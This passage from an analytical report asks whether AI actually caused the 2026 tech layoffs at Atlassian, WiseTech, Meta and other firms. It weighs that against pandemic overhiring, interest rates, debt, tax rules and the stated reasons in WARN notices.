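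## Atlassian and WiseTech: software companies that named AI

WiseTech Global, which makes software that freight companies use to manage shipments and customs paperwork, announced about 2,000 job cuts on February 25, 2026, a day before Block announced its own. Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking program Jira, announced about 1,600 on March 11. RationalFX counted 4,450 Australian job cuts, all of which it linked to AI, and these two Sydney-based companies account for 3,600 of them. AI could lead software companies like these to cut jobs either by doing employees' work or by making customers and investors doubt how much of the software people will still need.

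### What each company announced

Atlassian cut about 10% of its workforce. More than 900 of the jobs were in software research and development, according to Tech Newsday's *Atlassian cuts 10% of workforce as company restructures around AI* (2026), which also lists about 640 cuts in North America, 480 in Australia and 250 in India. Most of the cuts happened at once. In Atlassian's published memo (2026), chief executive Mike Cannon-Brookes told employees they would learn by email within 20 minutes whether they were affected or whether consultation was starting in their region.

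WiseTech's cuts were larger and slower, affecting about 29% of roughly 7,000 employees in 40 countries, according to Reuters' *WiseTech to axe a third of global workforce in two‑year AI pivot* (2026). They were to continue into the fiscal year ending in June 2027. WiseTech Global's *WTC reaffirms FY26 guidance & accelerates AI transformation* (2026) set out a plan to shrink product development and customer service by up to half. The plan included staff at e2open, an American supply-chain software company WiseTech had bought in August 2025.

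Each company gave several reasons:

| Reason | Atlassian | WiseTech |
|---|---|---|
| AI does the work | Fewer roles needed "in certain areas", which it didn't name | AI reviews code, writes tests and fixes defects, and an AI assistant lets customers help themselves |
| Different skills | "Primarily about adaptation" | Knowledge of logistics matters more, writing code by hand less |
| Money for AI | To "self-fund" investment in AI and in sales to large organizations | Not given |
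| Other reasons | Steady profits and faster decisions | Higher-margin revenue and a "higher-performance culture" |

Cannon-Brookes wrote that Atlassian's approach was not "AI replaces people", but that it would be "disingenuous" to pretend AI had no effect on the number of roles. He listed graduates among the people the company had tried to keep. This supports his explanation about skills, because a company that expected AI to take over junior work would have little reason to protect graduates. The Next Web's *Atlassian is cutting 1,600 jobs and replacing its CTO* recalled that in October 2025 he had predicted Atlassian would employ more engineers in five years. That forecast may still prove right, but it is harder to reconcile with the cuts he made five months later, more than half of which were in research and development.

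Atlassian's first reason is a budget shift like Oracle's, but toward AI products and salespeople instead of data centers. WiseTech's accounts show no such shift. Excluding e2open, its research and development spending fell from 34% of revenue to 30% in the year to June 2026, according to WiseTech Global's investor presentation (2026). In dollars, it fell slightly, from about $264 million to about $256 million.

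### How AI can threaten a software company's own market

Many software companies charge for each user, or "seat". Suppose a freight company pays $100 a month for each of its 100 clerks to use a program, or $120,000 a year. If AI agents let it handle the same shipments with 70 clerks, it will pay only $84,000. The software company loses 30% of its revenue from that customer, even though the customer is satisfied. It could also lose the customer entirely if AI makes it cheap enough for the freight company to build its own program.

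WiseTech took the first danger seriously well before the layoffs. Its co-founder Richard White said in WiseTech Global's *1H26 Results Investor Briefing* that it began planning a new pricing model in November 2024, because AI agents would put seat-based licenses at "substantial risk". Since December 2025 it has charged most customers of CargoWise, its main product, by transaction. WiseTech's own AI tools are meant to save those customers up to half of their labor costs, and under the old pricing those savings would have reduced WiseTech's revenue. Its chief executive, Zubin Appoo, was less worried about the second danger. He argued that nobody could reproduce CargoWise by prompting an AI model, because the product's value lies largely in its links to carriers and customs authorities and in its built-in legal rules.

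A share price depends on the profits investors expect over many years, so it can halve on a gloomy forecast while sales are still growing, long before any customer leaves. Managers then have a reason to cut staff to raise profits soon. A low share price also makes employees more expensive at companies that pay them partly in shares, because if the price halves, the company must give them twice as many shares to provide the same pay.

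Layoffs that happen this way pass the counterfactual test, even though AI hasn't done any of the work and customers haven't bought less. Cognizant cut jobs after demand had weakened, whereas here investors only expect it to weaken.

### Share prices and sales before the cuts

Atlassian fits this explanation well. By the week of the layoffs its shares had lost more than half their value since January, in a selloff of software stocks that traders called the "SaaSpocalypse", after "software as a service", or software sold by online subscription. But Cannon-Brookes reported that cloud revenue was growing by more than 25% a year and that contracted revenue still to come had risen by over 40%. More than 600 customers were each paying at least $1 million a year.

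Cannon-Brookes seemed to be responding to investors in the memo, though he didn't mention the share price. He wrote that software companies now faced a higher bar for growth and profitability, and he promised to reach sustained profits sooner under standard accounting rules, which count shares given to employees as a cost. Bloomberg's *Atlassian to Reduce 1,600 Jobs in the Latest AI-Linked Cuts* (2026) also pointed to an industry slowdown since the pandemic, but Atlassian's sales showed little sign of one, with growth of 25%.

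The loss of customers that investors feared had not happened by the summer. Atlassian's revenue rose 28% in the quarter to June and it moved from a loss to a profit, according to dpa-AFX's *Atlassian Swings To Q4 Profit As Revenue Jumps 28%* (2026). Its shares then rose more than 30%, as SiliconANGLE's *Atlassian stock skyrockets more than 30% as cloud growth roars back* (2026) reported. Investors could still be right, because customers on long contracts can't leave quickly.

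At WiseTech, the explanation is weaker. It had over 22,000 customers in February, and CargoWise revenue had grown 12% in the previous half-year, or 9% without acquisitions and currency changes. Fewer than 1% of CargoWise customers had left in any of the past 14 years. (The customer total had slipped to "more than 20,000" by August, but WiseTech had sold a subsidiary in June and was still losing some e2open subscribers.)

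WiseTech also had troubles unrelated to AI. Its shares fell 9.5% in one day in August 2025, when the company forecast lower profit margins because of e2open, according to The Market Online. Two months later, the securities regulator and federal police searched its premises over alleged improper trading, according to Michael West Media's *Local tech company defends AI job cuts as revenue soars*.

Debt was probably a bigger pressure. WiseTech had drawn $2.4 billion in loans, mainly to buy e2open, and its net finance costs rose from $3.5 million to $133.6 million in a year. A company with that interest bill has good reason to cut costs regardless of what AI can do. WiseTech had started an earlier efficiency program in August 2025, which removed more than 500 jobs. Its interim finance chief, Caroline Pham, later said the restructuring programs had helped it reduce its debt faster than planned.

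### What AI was doing at WiseTech by August

By August 2026, WiseTech had cut about 1,200 of the 2,000 roles. RationalFX had counted all 2,000 in the first quarter, although WiseTech did not confirm the first affected workers until about three months after its announcement, according to Information Age's *WiseTech's damaging AI layoffs hit by scandal*.

Appoo gave figures that allow a rough check of the claim about AI. He said in WiseTech Global's *FY26 Results Investor Briefing* that AI wrote or helped write more than 90% of the company's code, that engineering productivity had risen 45%, and that customer service staff completed support tickets 22% faster. By the same arithmetic as for Block, 69 engineers or 78 support workers could now do what 100 did before. WiseTech could halve a team without losing output only if productivity doubled, so the upper end of the February plan was an anticipatory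 cut.

If 2,000 jobs were half of the two departments, they had about 4,000 employees, and the 1,200 jobs cut so far are about 30% of that. This is close to what the measured gains would allow, especially among engineers. It is therefore more believable that AI has already replaced workers at WiseTech than at Block, where the measured gains were much smaller than the cuts.

However, WiseTech measures productivity with its own tool and didn't give a starting date for the 45%. Average productivity also rises if a company lays off its least productive engineers, even without AI, and WiseTech said it wanted a higher-performing workforce.

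WiseTech made 1,827 improvements to its CargoWise products in the year to June, nearly 50% more than the year before. It made 1,060 of them in the half-year to December and 767 in the next, when it announced and began the cuts. That was a fall of 28%, though still about a quarter more than in an average half of the previous year. A small fix counts the same as a major feature, and the launch of the new pricing model may have inflated the first-half total. Still, the figures are not evidence that smaller teams delivered more, as Appoo had told investors to expect.

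In February he had said that projects that once took six or seven months now took a day, according to Market Matters. An overall gain of 45% suggests that such projects were rare. He also said that two AI models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.3 Codex, allowed WiseTech to go ahead with the next phase of cuts "with precision". Both models were very recent, so the company can't have had long to test them before deciding to cut 2,000 jobs.

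Atlassian has not given comparable figures. In June its vice president of human resources argued that AI was speeding up individuals but slowing down teams (Campbell, 2026, *Atlassian's VP of HR on why AI is making teams slower*). If so, it is unlikely that AI had already made a tenth of its workforce unnecessary. But Atlassian sells software for coordinating teams, so it has a commercial interest in making this argument.

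### Replacement or excuse

AI seems to have been more than an excuse for Atlassian's 1,600 job cuts. The company was investing in AI products, and fear of AI had helped to halve its share price. Without AI, it would have had neither the new expense nor the angry shareholders, and most of the cuts would probably not have happened in March. But it would be wrong to say that AI replaced the employees, since Atlassian denied this and has offered no evidence of it.

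WiseTech's cuts have two good explanations that overlap. AI was evidently doing some of the work, and the company also needed savings after its expensive acquisition of e2open. WiseTech says its efficiency programs saved $115 million a year, of which $64 million came from integrating e2open and only $34 million from the AI program. These figures don't fully separate the two causes, because the AI program also covered e2open's staff. Some of the 1,200 jobs may have been duplicates that any buyer would have cut.

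Both companies had something to gain from mentioning AI. WiseTech's shares rose about 11% on the day of its announcement, according to RTTNews' *WiseTech H1 Profit Down, EBITDA Climbs; Backs FY26 Outlook*, although it published its half-year results at the same time. Atlassian's shares rose nearly 2% in after-hours trading, according to Ekpotu (2026) in *More Tech Layoffs*. In August, CargoWise's growth of 11% missed WiseTech's forecast of 14% to 21%, and WiseTech's shares fell almost 7% to A$42.32, below their level after the February jump. Investors evidently wanted more sales as well as lower costs.

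### What the unions objected to

The union Professionals Australia, which represents tech workers, objected mainly to how WiseTech was handling the cuts and didn't claim that AI was a pretext. In a release on Medianet, it reported that more than 590 employees, over half of the company's Australian technical staff, had signed a petition for fair redundancy packages, transparency and genuine consultation. The workers said they didn't oppose AI but objected to being told for months that it might take over their jobs while managers expected them to perform at full capacity. Within eight weeks, union membership had passed 30% of the technical workforce, according to People Matters.

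Australian employment law has no specific rules on AI, but employers often have to consult staff about major changes. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) advises that replacing jobs with AI may justify redundancies, provided the employer has tested and documented its reasons. An Australian employer that blames AI for layoffs may therefore have to defend that explanation to its staff, although investors rarely require it to do so.

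The union also fought a clause that would stop laid-off employees from joining competitors. With almost 200 Australian employees facing redundancy, WiseTech narrowed the clause to four rival companies for 12 months, according to Information Age's *Sacked WiseTech staff banned from four rival firms*. The clause makes more sense if these employees have expertise in logistics software that AI lacks, because WiseTech would have little to fear from a rival hiring them if AI could do everything they did. Appoo had called this kind of expertise critical to the company.

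By November, unions elsewhere in Australia more directly accused companies of using AI as cover for moving jobs abroad. *The AI layoff question* (Duneja, 2026) reports that the airline Qantas planned to cut 850 jobs and transfer some of the work to the consultancy Accenture, mainly in India, before automating it. Uri Gal of the University of Sydney Business School asked why the work had to go to other people first if AI was making the jobs redundant. Telstra, another company on RationalFX's AI list, moved some work from its AI joint venture with Accenture to India.

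There is little sign that Atlassian or WiseTech sent the work offshore. Atlassian cut jobs in India too, though without its headcount in each country it's impossible to tell whether India lost a smaller share of its jobs than other countries did. WiseTech's AI program saves only about $28,000 a year per role. That figure excludes pay that WiseTech records as investment in software, which makes up roughly half of its development spending, but even twice as much would be low for an Australian engineer. Severance and other restructuring costs came to about $20,000 per role, against $124,000 at Block. WiseTech seems to have cut many of its jobs in countries where pay is low, the opposite of what one would expect from a company sending work offshore.

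## Pandemic hiring and interest rates as the cause: Meta and the other large companies

WiseTech's debts gave it a reason unrelated to AI to cut jobs. Those who called AI a scapegoat in the spring thought nearly every large company had such a reason, because it still had too many employees from pandemic hiring and higher interest rates had made them harder to afford. Meta is a good test of this argument because it nearly doubled its workforce between 2019 and 2022, announced a 10% cut in April 2026, and has Marc Andreessen, who made the argument most bluntly, on its board.

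### What Andreessen and Altman said

On the podcast 20VC in March, host Harry Stebbings asked why every chief executive he met was freezing or reducing headcount. Marc Andreessen first blamed interest rates, which had risen from zero to 5% and forced companies to redo their financial plans. He also blamed a hiring binge during the pandemic, when borrowing cost almost nothing and managers lost their discipline as work moved online. He said companies now "all have the silver bullet excuse: Ah, it's AI." *Marc Andreessen says AI layoffs are a farce* (Angelo, 2026) quotes his estimate that essentially every large company is overstaffed by at least 25%, most of them by 50% and many by 75%.

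He offered no data for these percentages. A company that needs 100 people and employs 125 is overstaffed by 25%, and would have to cut 20% of its staff to reach the right size. A company overstaffed by 75% would have to cut 43%. By that standard, Block's 40% cut was about what a badly overstaffed company needed, while Amazon and Meta, which cut 9% and 10%, would have to cut much more. But if large companies have had this many surplus staff since 2022, the surplus alone can't explain why tech layoffs more than doubled between early 2025 and early 2026. Something else must have led managers to act on it, and AI is one possibility.

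Andreessen also made the much broader claim that the idea of AI displacing labor is "100% incorrect". He thinks it rests on the "lump of labor" fallacy, the belief that the economy contains a fixed amount of work, so any work a machine does is lost to people. Economists generally agree that this belief is false, but that has little bearing on whether AI caused the layoffs. Even if the economy created a new job for every programmer who lost one to AI, AI would still have caused those layoffs.

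Altman was more careful, at least at first. In February he told CNBC-TV18 at a summit in India that there was "some AI washing" and also "some real displacement by AI of different kinds of jobs", but that he didn't know the proportions. *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he expected AI's real effect on jobs to become "palpable" in the next few years.

On March 11, Sam Altman told an infrastructure conference that "almost every company that does layoffs is blaming AI" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*). This was an exaggeration. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026) found that employers cited AI for a quarter of the cuts it counted that month and 23% of those in the first half of the year. The share was probably higher in tech, but even there, Amazon didn't mention AI in its January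 memo, and Oracle seems not to have mentioned it in its email to staff.

Altman later went further, telling CNBC that the companies he knew that had adopted AI the most were also hiring the most, while those talking about AI layoffs were generally "the ones adopting AI the least". Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Softens AI Warning, Says Companies Using AI Are Hiring More* treated this as a notable change from his earlier warnings. Block and WiseTech are clear exceptions, since both made deep job cuts, blamed AI and use it for most of their programming. Where the pattern holds, it may only be because fast-growing companies can afford both AI and more staff.

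### How much evidence the articles added

Much of the scapegoat argument in the press came from Hodjat, Altman and Andreessen. TechSpot (2026) combined the Nikkei figures with Hodjat's remark and Altman's from February. Tom's Hardware and TechRadar also relied on Nikkei and Hodjat. The Washington Post article that Slashdot excerpted used Andreessen's "silver bullet" and Altman's remark from March. All four articles made the same argument, and each added much less new evidence than a reader might expect from the repetition.

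These remarks also didn't draw on knowledge of particular layoffs. Hodjat said he didn't know whether the cuts were related to productivity gains, and Altman said he didn't know the percentage. Andreessen has served on Meta's board, but he said he was certain because AI had been so limited before December, which is an argument about the technology rather than about any company's layoffs.

The argument also predates the 2026 layoffs. *Is AI really behind layoffs, or just a convenient excuse for companies?*, an earlier TechSpot piece by midian182, reported that Fabian Stephany of the Oxford Internet Institute had accused companies of "scapegoating" AI, and that critics traced the cuts to pandemic overhiring. In June 2026 the Princeton computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told NPR's Steve Inskeep that AI was a "convenient excuse" for mass layoffs (*Computer scientist on why he believes mass layoffs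 due to AI*, Inskeep 2026). Neither Stephany nor Kapoor runs an AI company or a fund that invests in AI companies, so the view isn't confined to people with Andreessen's and Altman's interests.

Martha Gimbel, who directs the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, told Fortune that companies were using AI to explain away shrinking margins and revenue, when they had really failed to cope with cautious consumers and geopolitical tensions. This may well be true of some employers, but not of Amazon, Block or Atlassian, where sales were growing strongly.

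Two of the articles included their own evidence. The Washington Post compared the headcounts of Amazon, Google and Meta with those of 2022. The Economist's *The tech jobs bust is real. Don't blame AI (yet)* (2026) reported that Amazon, Meta and five other tech giants had barely added employees from 2022 to 2025, and that total employment in San Francisco had fallen 3% since the start of 2023. A summary of the Brisbane Times version, *The Tech Jobs Bust is Real* (2026), attributes the bust to high interest rates, a correction of post-pandemic hiring, and outsourcing. The "(yet)" in the Economist's title is an important qualification because, according to the summary, tools such as Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code were just beginning to show that they might replace engineers.

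The Washington Examiner published both sides of the debate. In June, *AI layoffs are here. Major retraining effort is needed* took the job losses as given and called for spending on new skills. In July, the paper ran the op-ed with "88,000 layoffs" in its headline, by Jay Rogers, whose job is reviewing investment proposals.

Rogers attributed the 88,000 to "RAISE, the outfit that tracks AI-related layoffs", presumably RAISE US, a retraining nonprofit that started in late June. *One of the Democratic Party's brightest stars is co-founding a group* (Boak, 2026) describes the nonprofit's founders, its $500 million and its plans for four states, but mentions no layoff count. The figure almost certainly comes from Challenger, which counted 87,714 AI-attributed cuts across all American industries from January to May (Outlook Business, 2026). So the 88,000 were not all tech jobs, and they reflect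 the reasons employers gave, whereas Rogers wrote that the tally pinned them "directly on AI". The figure was also out of date, because Challenger had published a total of 101,743 nine days before the op-ed appeared.

Rogers had a stronger case when he objected to how cable news treated the June employment figures. The economy added 57,000 jobs that month, 128,000 fewer than economists had expected, and according to the Washington Examiner, Rogers complained that commentators immediately blamed AI. Employers attributed 14,029 cuts to AI in June. Even if all those workers had left immediately, the cuts would account for about a ninth of the shortfall. AI could also have held back hiring, which layoff counts don't measure. Rogers's own evidence was that most AI business plans he receives are sales pitches. That may be true of companies looking for investors, but it is not evidence about companies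 laying people off.

### What Andreessen and Altman stand to gain

Andreessen's venture capital firm invests in AI companies, and Altman runs one. Both benefit if the public doesn't blame AI for lost jobs, since public anger can lead to regulation. Altman made his March remark while listing the reasons AI is unpopular, and he complained at the same time that people blame data centers for higher electricity prices.

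Altman's interests are mixed, because he also sells AI to companies that hope to spend less on labor. At the same conference, he predicted that AI agents would soon handle tasks lasting days or weeks, and described founders in India trying to build "zero person" start-ups. His position may be correct, but it is also convenient, since he can avoid blame for current layoffs while promising customers future savings. Others in the industry have reason to exaggerate AI's effect on jobs. David Stout, founder of the company WebAI, wrote in Fortune that founders talk up mass displacement because they are under pressure to justify enormous investments.

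A reader can reasonably give all of these opinions little weight and look instead at interest rates and headcounts, which don't depend on who cites them.

### How interest rates reach hiring

Interest rates matter most for projects that take years to pay off. At 1% interest, compounded annually, one would have to set aside about $90.50 today to have $100 in ten years, so that is what the future $100 is worth now. At 5%, it is worth only about $61.40. For $100 due in one year, the same rise in rates lowers today's value by less than $4.

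Suppose a company can spend $75 million on engineers today to build a product that will bring in $100 million in ten years. At an interest rate of 1%, that income is worth $90.5 million today, and the company should hire the engineers. At 5%, it is worth $61.4 million, and the project loses money. The company would hire in 2021 and regret it in 2023 solely because interest rates had risen.

Higher interest rates affect technology companies more than most because much of their value lies in profits they hope to make later. Start-ups also depend on investors, who can earn a decent return on government bonds when rates are high. Fortune (2024) reported in January 2024 that higher rates had led many tech companies to focus on profit instead of revenue growth. The game-software company Unity had just announced it would cut a quarter of its staff, about 1,800 people.

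The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, cut its short-term interest rate to almost zero in March 2020, raised it from March 2022 to July 2023, and began cutting it again in September 2024. For a ten-year project, however, the yield on ten-year government bonds, which investors set by trading, is a better guide.

| End of year | Federal Reserve's target rate | Ten-year bond yield | Value of $100 due in ten years |
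|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2020 | 0–0.25% | 0.9% | $91 |
| 2021 | 0–0.25% | 1.5% | $86 |
| 2022 | 4.25–4.50% | 3.9% | $68 |
| 2023 | 5.25–5.50% | 3.9% | $68 |
| 2024 | 4.25–4.50% | 4.6% | $64 |
| 2025 | 3.50–3.75% | 4.2% | $66 |

Critics could object to Andreessen's argument that interest rates were already falling when the layoffs of early 2026 began. He could answer that only the short-term rate had fallen much. The ten-year yield was higher at the end of 2025 than at the end of 2023, so projects with distant payoffs were still worth about as little as before.

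That answer is correct, but it doesn't help him much. Most of the drop in the last column happened in 2022, just before the largest wave of tech layoffs, and the value has stayed between $64 and $68 at every year-end since. Interest rates therefore explain the cuts of late 2022 and 2023 very well, but they poorly explain layoffs that declined for two years and then jumped.

Some effects of higher rates arrive late. A company that took out a five-year loan at 2% in 2021 has to refinance it in 2026, probably at two or three times the rate. This could hurt smaller companies with a lot of debt, but it is unlikely to have hurt Meta, Alphabet or Microsoft, which were among the most profitable companies in the world.

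High rates also affect every industry, but layoffs rose in only some of them in 2026. Tech job cuts tracked by Challenger rose 83% in the first half of the year, to 139,156. Outside technology and government, announced cuts fell 24% overall, although they rose in 13 of the 28 remaining industries, including transportation and health care. In real estate, which depends on borrowing about as heavily as any industry, they fell from 1,364 to 321. Tech could be more sensitive to rates than other industries, for the reason above, but if rates caused the new layoffs, it is hard to see why real estate cuts fell.

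### The tax change of 2022

American tax law gave software companies another reason to cut costs. Until 2022, a company could deduct all its research spending, including software developers' pay, from its taxable profit in the same year. Starting in 2022, a provision of the 2017 tax law made companies spread the deduction over five years, or 15 years for research done abroad. The five-year period started in the middle of the first year, so a company could deduct only 10% of its domestic research costs that year.

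A start-up that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers in the United States would have owed no income tax before 2022, because it made no profit. Under the new rule it could deduct only $100,000, so it had a taxable profit of $900,000 and owed $189,000 at the corporate rate of 21%. It would have had to borrow the money or lay off a developer or two.

The tax change mostly delayed deductions. A company with steady research costs could deduct the equivalent of 30% of a year's spending in the second year (10% of the new spending and 20% of the previous year's), 50% in the third and 70% in the fourth. The change hurt most in 2022 and 2023, and it hurt small companies without spare cash more than large ones. In July 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research, effective from the start of that year.

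The tax change may well have contributed to the earlier layoffs, but it can hardly explain those of early 2026, because the rule for American developers was gone by then. Since the 15-year rule for foreign research remains, the new law, if anything, made developers in the United States cheaper compared with those abroad. That should have discouraged the outsourcing that the Economist article listed among the causes of the layoffs.

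### Meta's headcount from 2019 to 2025

Meta publishes its number of employees every year. Changes in its revenue per employee give a rough idea of whether it was hiring faster than its business grew.

| End of year | Employees | Change | Revenue per employee |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2019 | 44,942 | | $1.57 million |
| 2020 | 58,604 | +13,662 | $1.47 million |
| 2021 | 71,970 | +13,366 | $1.64 million |
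| 2022 | 86,482 | +14,512 | $1.35 million |
| 2023 | 67,317 | −19,165 | $2.00 million |
| 2024 | 74,067 | +6,750 | $2.22 million |
| 2025 | 78,865 | +4,798 | $2.55 million |

Meta's overhiring is easy to see in 2022, when the company added 14,500 people while its revenue fell slightly. In November of that year, Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, announced 11,000 layoffs and told employees that he had wrongly expected the pandemic's surge in online activity to last. Four months later he announced another 10,000 and warned that higher interest rates could keep the economy lean for years. These were the same two reasons Andreessen gave on the podcast three years later. Zuckerberg did not need AI as an excuse, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only three weeks after the first round.

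The 10% cut of April 2026 is much harder to explain this way. After the correction of 2023, Meta hired again and grew by about 11,500 people over the next two years. The cut removes roughly 7,900 people, or two thirds of that growth, and leaves Meta with about 71,000, still more than it had at the end of 2023. If Meta had surplus staff in April, most of that surplus came from growth in 2024 and 2025, when the pandemic was over and interest rates were high. Some of the people who lost their jobs may have joined in 2021, but that doesn't change these totals.

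Revenue per employee also suggests that Meta was not overstaffed. It rose by 62% from 2019 to 2025, while American consumer prices rose by about a quarter. Andreessen could reply, correctly, that Meta's revenue comes from advertising and is a poor measure of how busy its staff are, so a company earning $2.55 million per employee can still have thousands of people with nothing useful to do. But then the figure could never count against his claim, and he would need other evidence that those people were surplus.

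A different version of the overhiring argument fits Meta better. SocialTalent quotes Rishi Jaluria, an analyst at the bank RBC, saying of the large tech companies, "They are moving from one bet to the next." On this view, Meta's mistake was more in what it hired people for than in how many it hired. In January 2026 Meta cut roughly 1,500 jobs in Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division, which had grown when the company renamed itself after the "metaverse" in 2021. Those layoffs look like a late correction of a pandemic bet, and Meta might have made them even without AI as its next bet, though perhaps later.

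Meta attributed its April cut to a budget shift rather than to overhiring or replacement. *Meta and Microsoft have joined the tech layoff tsunami* (Riemer, 2026) quotes Meta's chief people officer, Janelle Gale, as saying that the layoffs would help "offset the other investments we're making". Oracle never openly described such a shift. Meta was planning to spend more than $115 billion in 2026, much of it on data centers for AI. Evercore ISI expected the cut to save $3 billion a year, less than 3% of that planned spending.

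Meta also seems to have cut jobs to become more efficient. Angelo mentioned reports in March that Meta was planning large layoffs because employees with AI got more done, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote in May that the company had attributed the cuts partly to the effects of AI. Meta hasn't shown how much work AI took over.

Meta would probably have cut some of these jobs without AI, because it trims its staff even in good years. In early 2025 it dismissed about 5% of employees as low performers, but it hired enough people to end that year larger than it began. Its revenue grew by 22% in 2025, so it had no obvious need to shrink, except for the cost of its AI plans. By the counterfactual test, most of the April cut was therefore due to AI, through its effect on the budget. Andreessen's explanation is weakest for Meta, the one large company he helps to oversee.

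### Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft

*Big Tech's hiring boom is over* reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Apple added nearly a million employees between 2019 and 2022. They have since announced over 100,000 job cuts, but only Meta is smaller than at its 2022 peak. Four of the companies report the following employee numbers, in thousands (Microsoft's are for June, the others' for December).

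| Company | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon | 798 | 1,541 | 1,576 |
| Microsoft | 144 | 221 | 228 |
| Alphabet | 119 | 190 | 191 |
| Meta | 45 | 86 | 79 |

The Washington Post correctly found that Amazon, Google and Meta together employ about as many people as they did in 2022, but Amazon accounts for 85% of the total. Wolf Street's *Despite 4 Years of Mass-Layoffs at Alphabet & Amazon, Headcount Rose* (2026) points out that most Amazon employees work in warehouses and delivery. If AI replaced half of Amazon's office staff, the three-company total would fall by only about a tenth. The finding also holds for Alphabet and Meta alone, which together had 277,000 employees in 2022 and 270,000 in 2025.

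These figures fit neither explanation well. Alphabet cut 12,000 jobs in 2023 but has since added as many, and at the end of 2025 it was at its 2022 size. If AI had replaced workers at these companies on a large scale by then, Alphabet should have been shrinking. But if Alphabet had far too many employees in 2022, it hasn't corrected that, because it has as many now.

People who blame overhiring can argue that Alphabet's revenue grew by over 40% from 2022 to 2025, so a workforce that was too large for the business in 2022 may have been about right by 2025, even without cuts. But if Alphabet had grown into its workforce, it would have had no surplus left to cut in 2026. People who blame AI can argue that Alphabet would have hired tens of thousands more people as its revenue rose if AI hadn't made its staff more productive. Headcount data can't confirm or rule this out. Even if it's true, it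 would mean that AI prevented hiring at Alphabet, not that it caused layoffs.

A total can also stay steady while much changes within it. Fortune (2024) reported that Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees in January 2024 that Google would save money in some departments and spend more on newer fields such as AI. Google was therefore already moving money from some employees to AI two years before the dispute over the 80,000. The Washington Post concluded that the giants might be "recalibrating to spend the same, or more, on different people and projects". The Berkeley economist Enrico Moretti told the Financial Times, as quoted by SocialTalent, that AI employment was growing rapidly. In the first half of 2026, American tech companies announced plans to hire 14,761 people, nearly three times as many as a year earlier but only about a tenth as many as they planned to cut.

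In April 2026, Microsoft offered voluntary early retirement to about 7% of its American workforce, or nearly 9,000 people. The offer makes most sense as a way to save money, since long-serving employees tend to be well paid. It was poorly suited to removing jobs that AI had taken over, because the company couldn't be sure who would accept, and to undoing pandemic hiring, because people near retirement have usually been there for a long time. Like Meta, Microsoft was investing heavily in AI at the time, so a budget shift is the most likely explanation, though this is only an inference from the timing and the method.

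### Why the layoffs rose again

Tech companies began correcting their pandemic hiring in 2022. In the Layoffs.fyi count, first-quarter tech layoffs fell from 167,674 in 2023 to 57,269 in 2024, according to TechRadar, and then to under 30,000 in 2025, as expected if companies were working through a surplus of staff. The count more than doubled in 2026 without another hiring surge like the pandemic's, so those who blame pandemic hiring have to explain why it caused more layoffs after two years of decline.

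Those who blame pandemic hiring could explain in several ways why some surplus staff remained in 2026. Managers may have needed years to find out which projects would fail, as with Reality Labs. They may have cut in stages to protect morale, or because they couldn't tell in 2023 how few people they could manage with. Amazon's two rounds, which followed 27,000 cuts three years earlier, could be an example. None of this explains why so many companies dealt with their surplus in the same few months.

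The most plausible answer is that overhiring left companies with people they could spare, and AI led them to cut those people in 2026. A company may have put up with a somewhat bloated department for years, until it needed money for data centers, or until Block's share price jumped and layoffs in the name of AI began to look attractive. Andreessen's "silver bullet excuse" fits this account, perhaps better than he intended. If companies had wanted to cut jobs for three years and did it only once AI gave them an excuse, those people would have kept their jobs for longer without AI, so the layoffs would not be AI washing in the strict sense.

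Employers' stated reasons don't help much in choosing between these accounts, because the Challenger report has no category for overhiring or interest rates. Cuts made to correct pandemic hiring would probably appear under restructuring (54,661 cuts in the first half of 2026), cost-cutting (34,218), or market and economic conditions (82,115). Together these categories total about 171,000 cuts, well above the 101,743 for AI. AI was the leading single reason partly because the competing explanations are split across several categories.

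## What employers say in legal notices and surveys

Challenger records the reasons employers give in their layoff announcements, which they write with investors and reporters in mind. Employers have given AI a much smaller role in their notices to state labor departments and their answers to researchers, at least for layoffs they have already made.

### New York's checkbox

In January 2025, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, told the state's labor department to collect more information from employers that file WARN notices. Since March 2025, the form has had a checkbox for layoffs to which "technological innovation or automation" contributed, according to the National Law Review. An employer that ticks it has to name the technology. New York was the first state to require this, according to *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025).

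By February 2026 more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had ticked the box, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). The companies included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which had talked about adopting AI.

These three are weak examples of companies contradicting themselves. A company can adopt AI and lay people off for other reasons, and Amazon's chief executive had told investors that AI was not behind its cuts, so the company would be expected to leave the box empty. A better test would be an employer that blamed AI in public and then left the box empty.

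How surprising it is that none of the 160 companies ticked the box depends on how many companies blame AI for layoffs. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers attributed 54,694 announced cuts to AI from January to November 2025, about 5% of all cuts in the Challenger report. If 5% of companies also blamed AI on the form, about eight of the 160 would be expected to tick the box, and the chance that none would is below one in a thousand. But the share of companies that blame AI is probably much smaller than the share of jobs, because a few large employers can account for most of the AI-attributed cuts. If only 1% of companies blame AI, there is a one-in-five chance that none of the 160 would tick the box.

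Later articles seem to have repeated this count rather than updated it. The National Law Review also gave "more than 160" a little over a year after the change, and in December Giella wrote only that no notice had cited AI in the form's first year. The February count came after both of Amazon's large rounds but before Block, Atlassian, Oracle and Meta announced theirs. It is therefore mostly evidence about 2025, though people cite it against the AI explanation for the 2026 layoffs.

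### Why an empty box is weak evidence

Many layoffs never appear on the form. According to SHRM, New York employers with at least 50 full-time employees have to file a notice if they lay off 25 or more people who make up at least a third of the staff at one location, or 250 people in total. A company that lays off 200 of the 1,000 people in its Manhattan office is below both limits. Before the form changed, SHRM warned that WARN notices were a flawed way to track AI layoffs.

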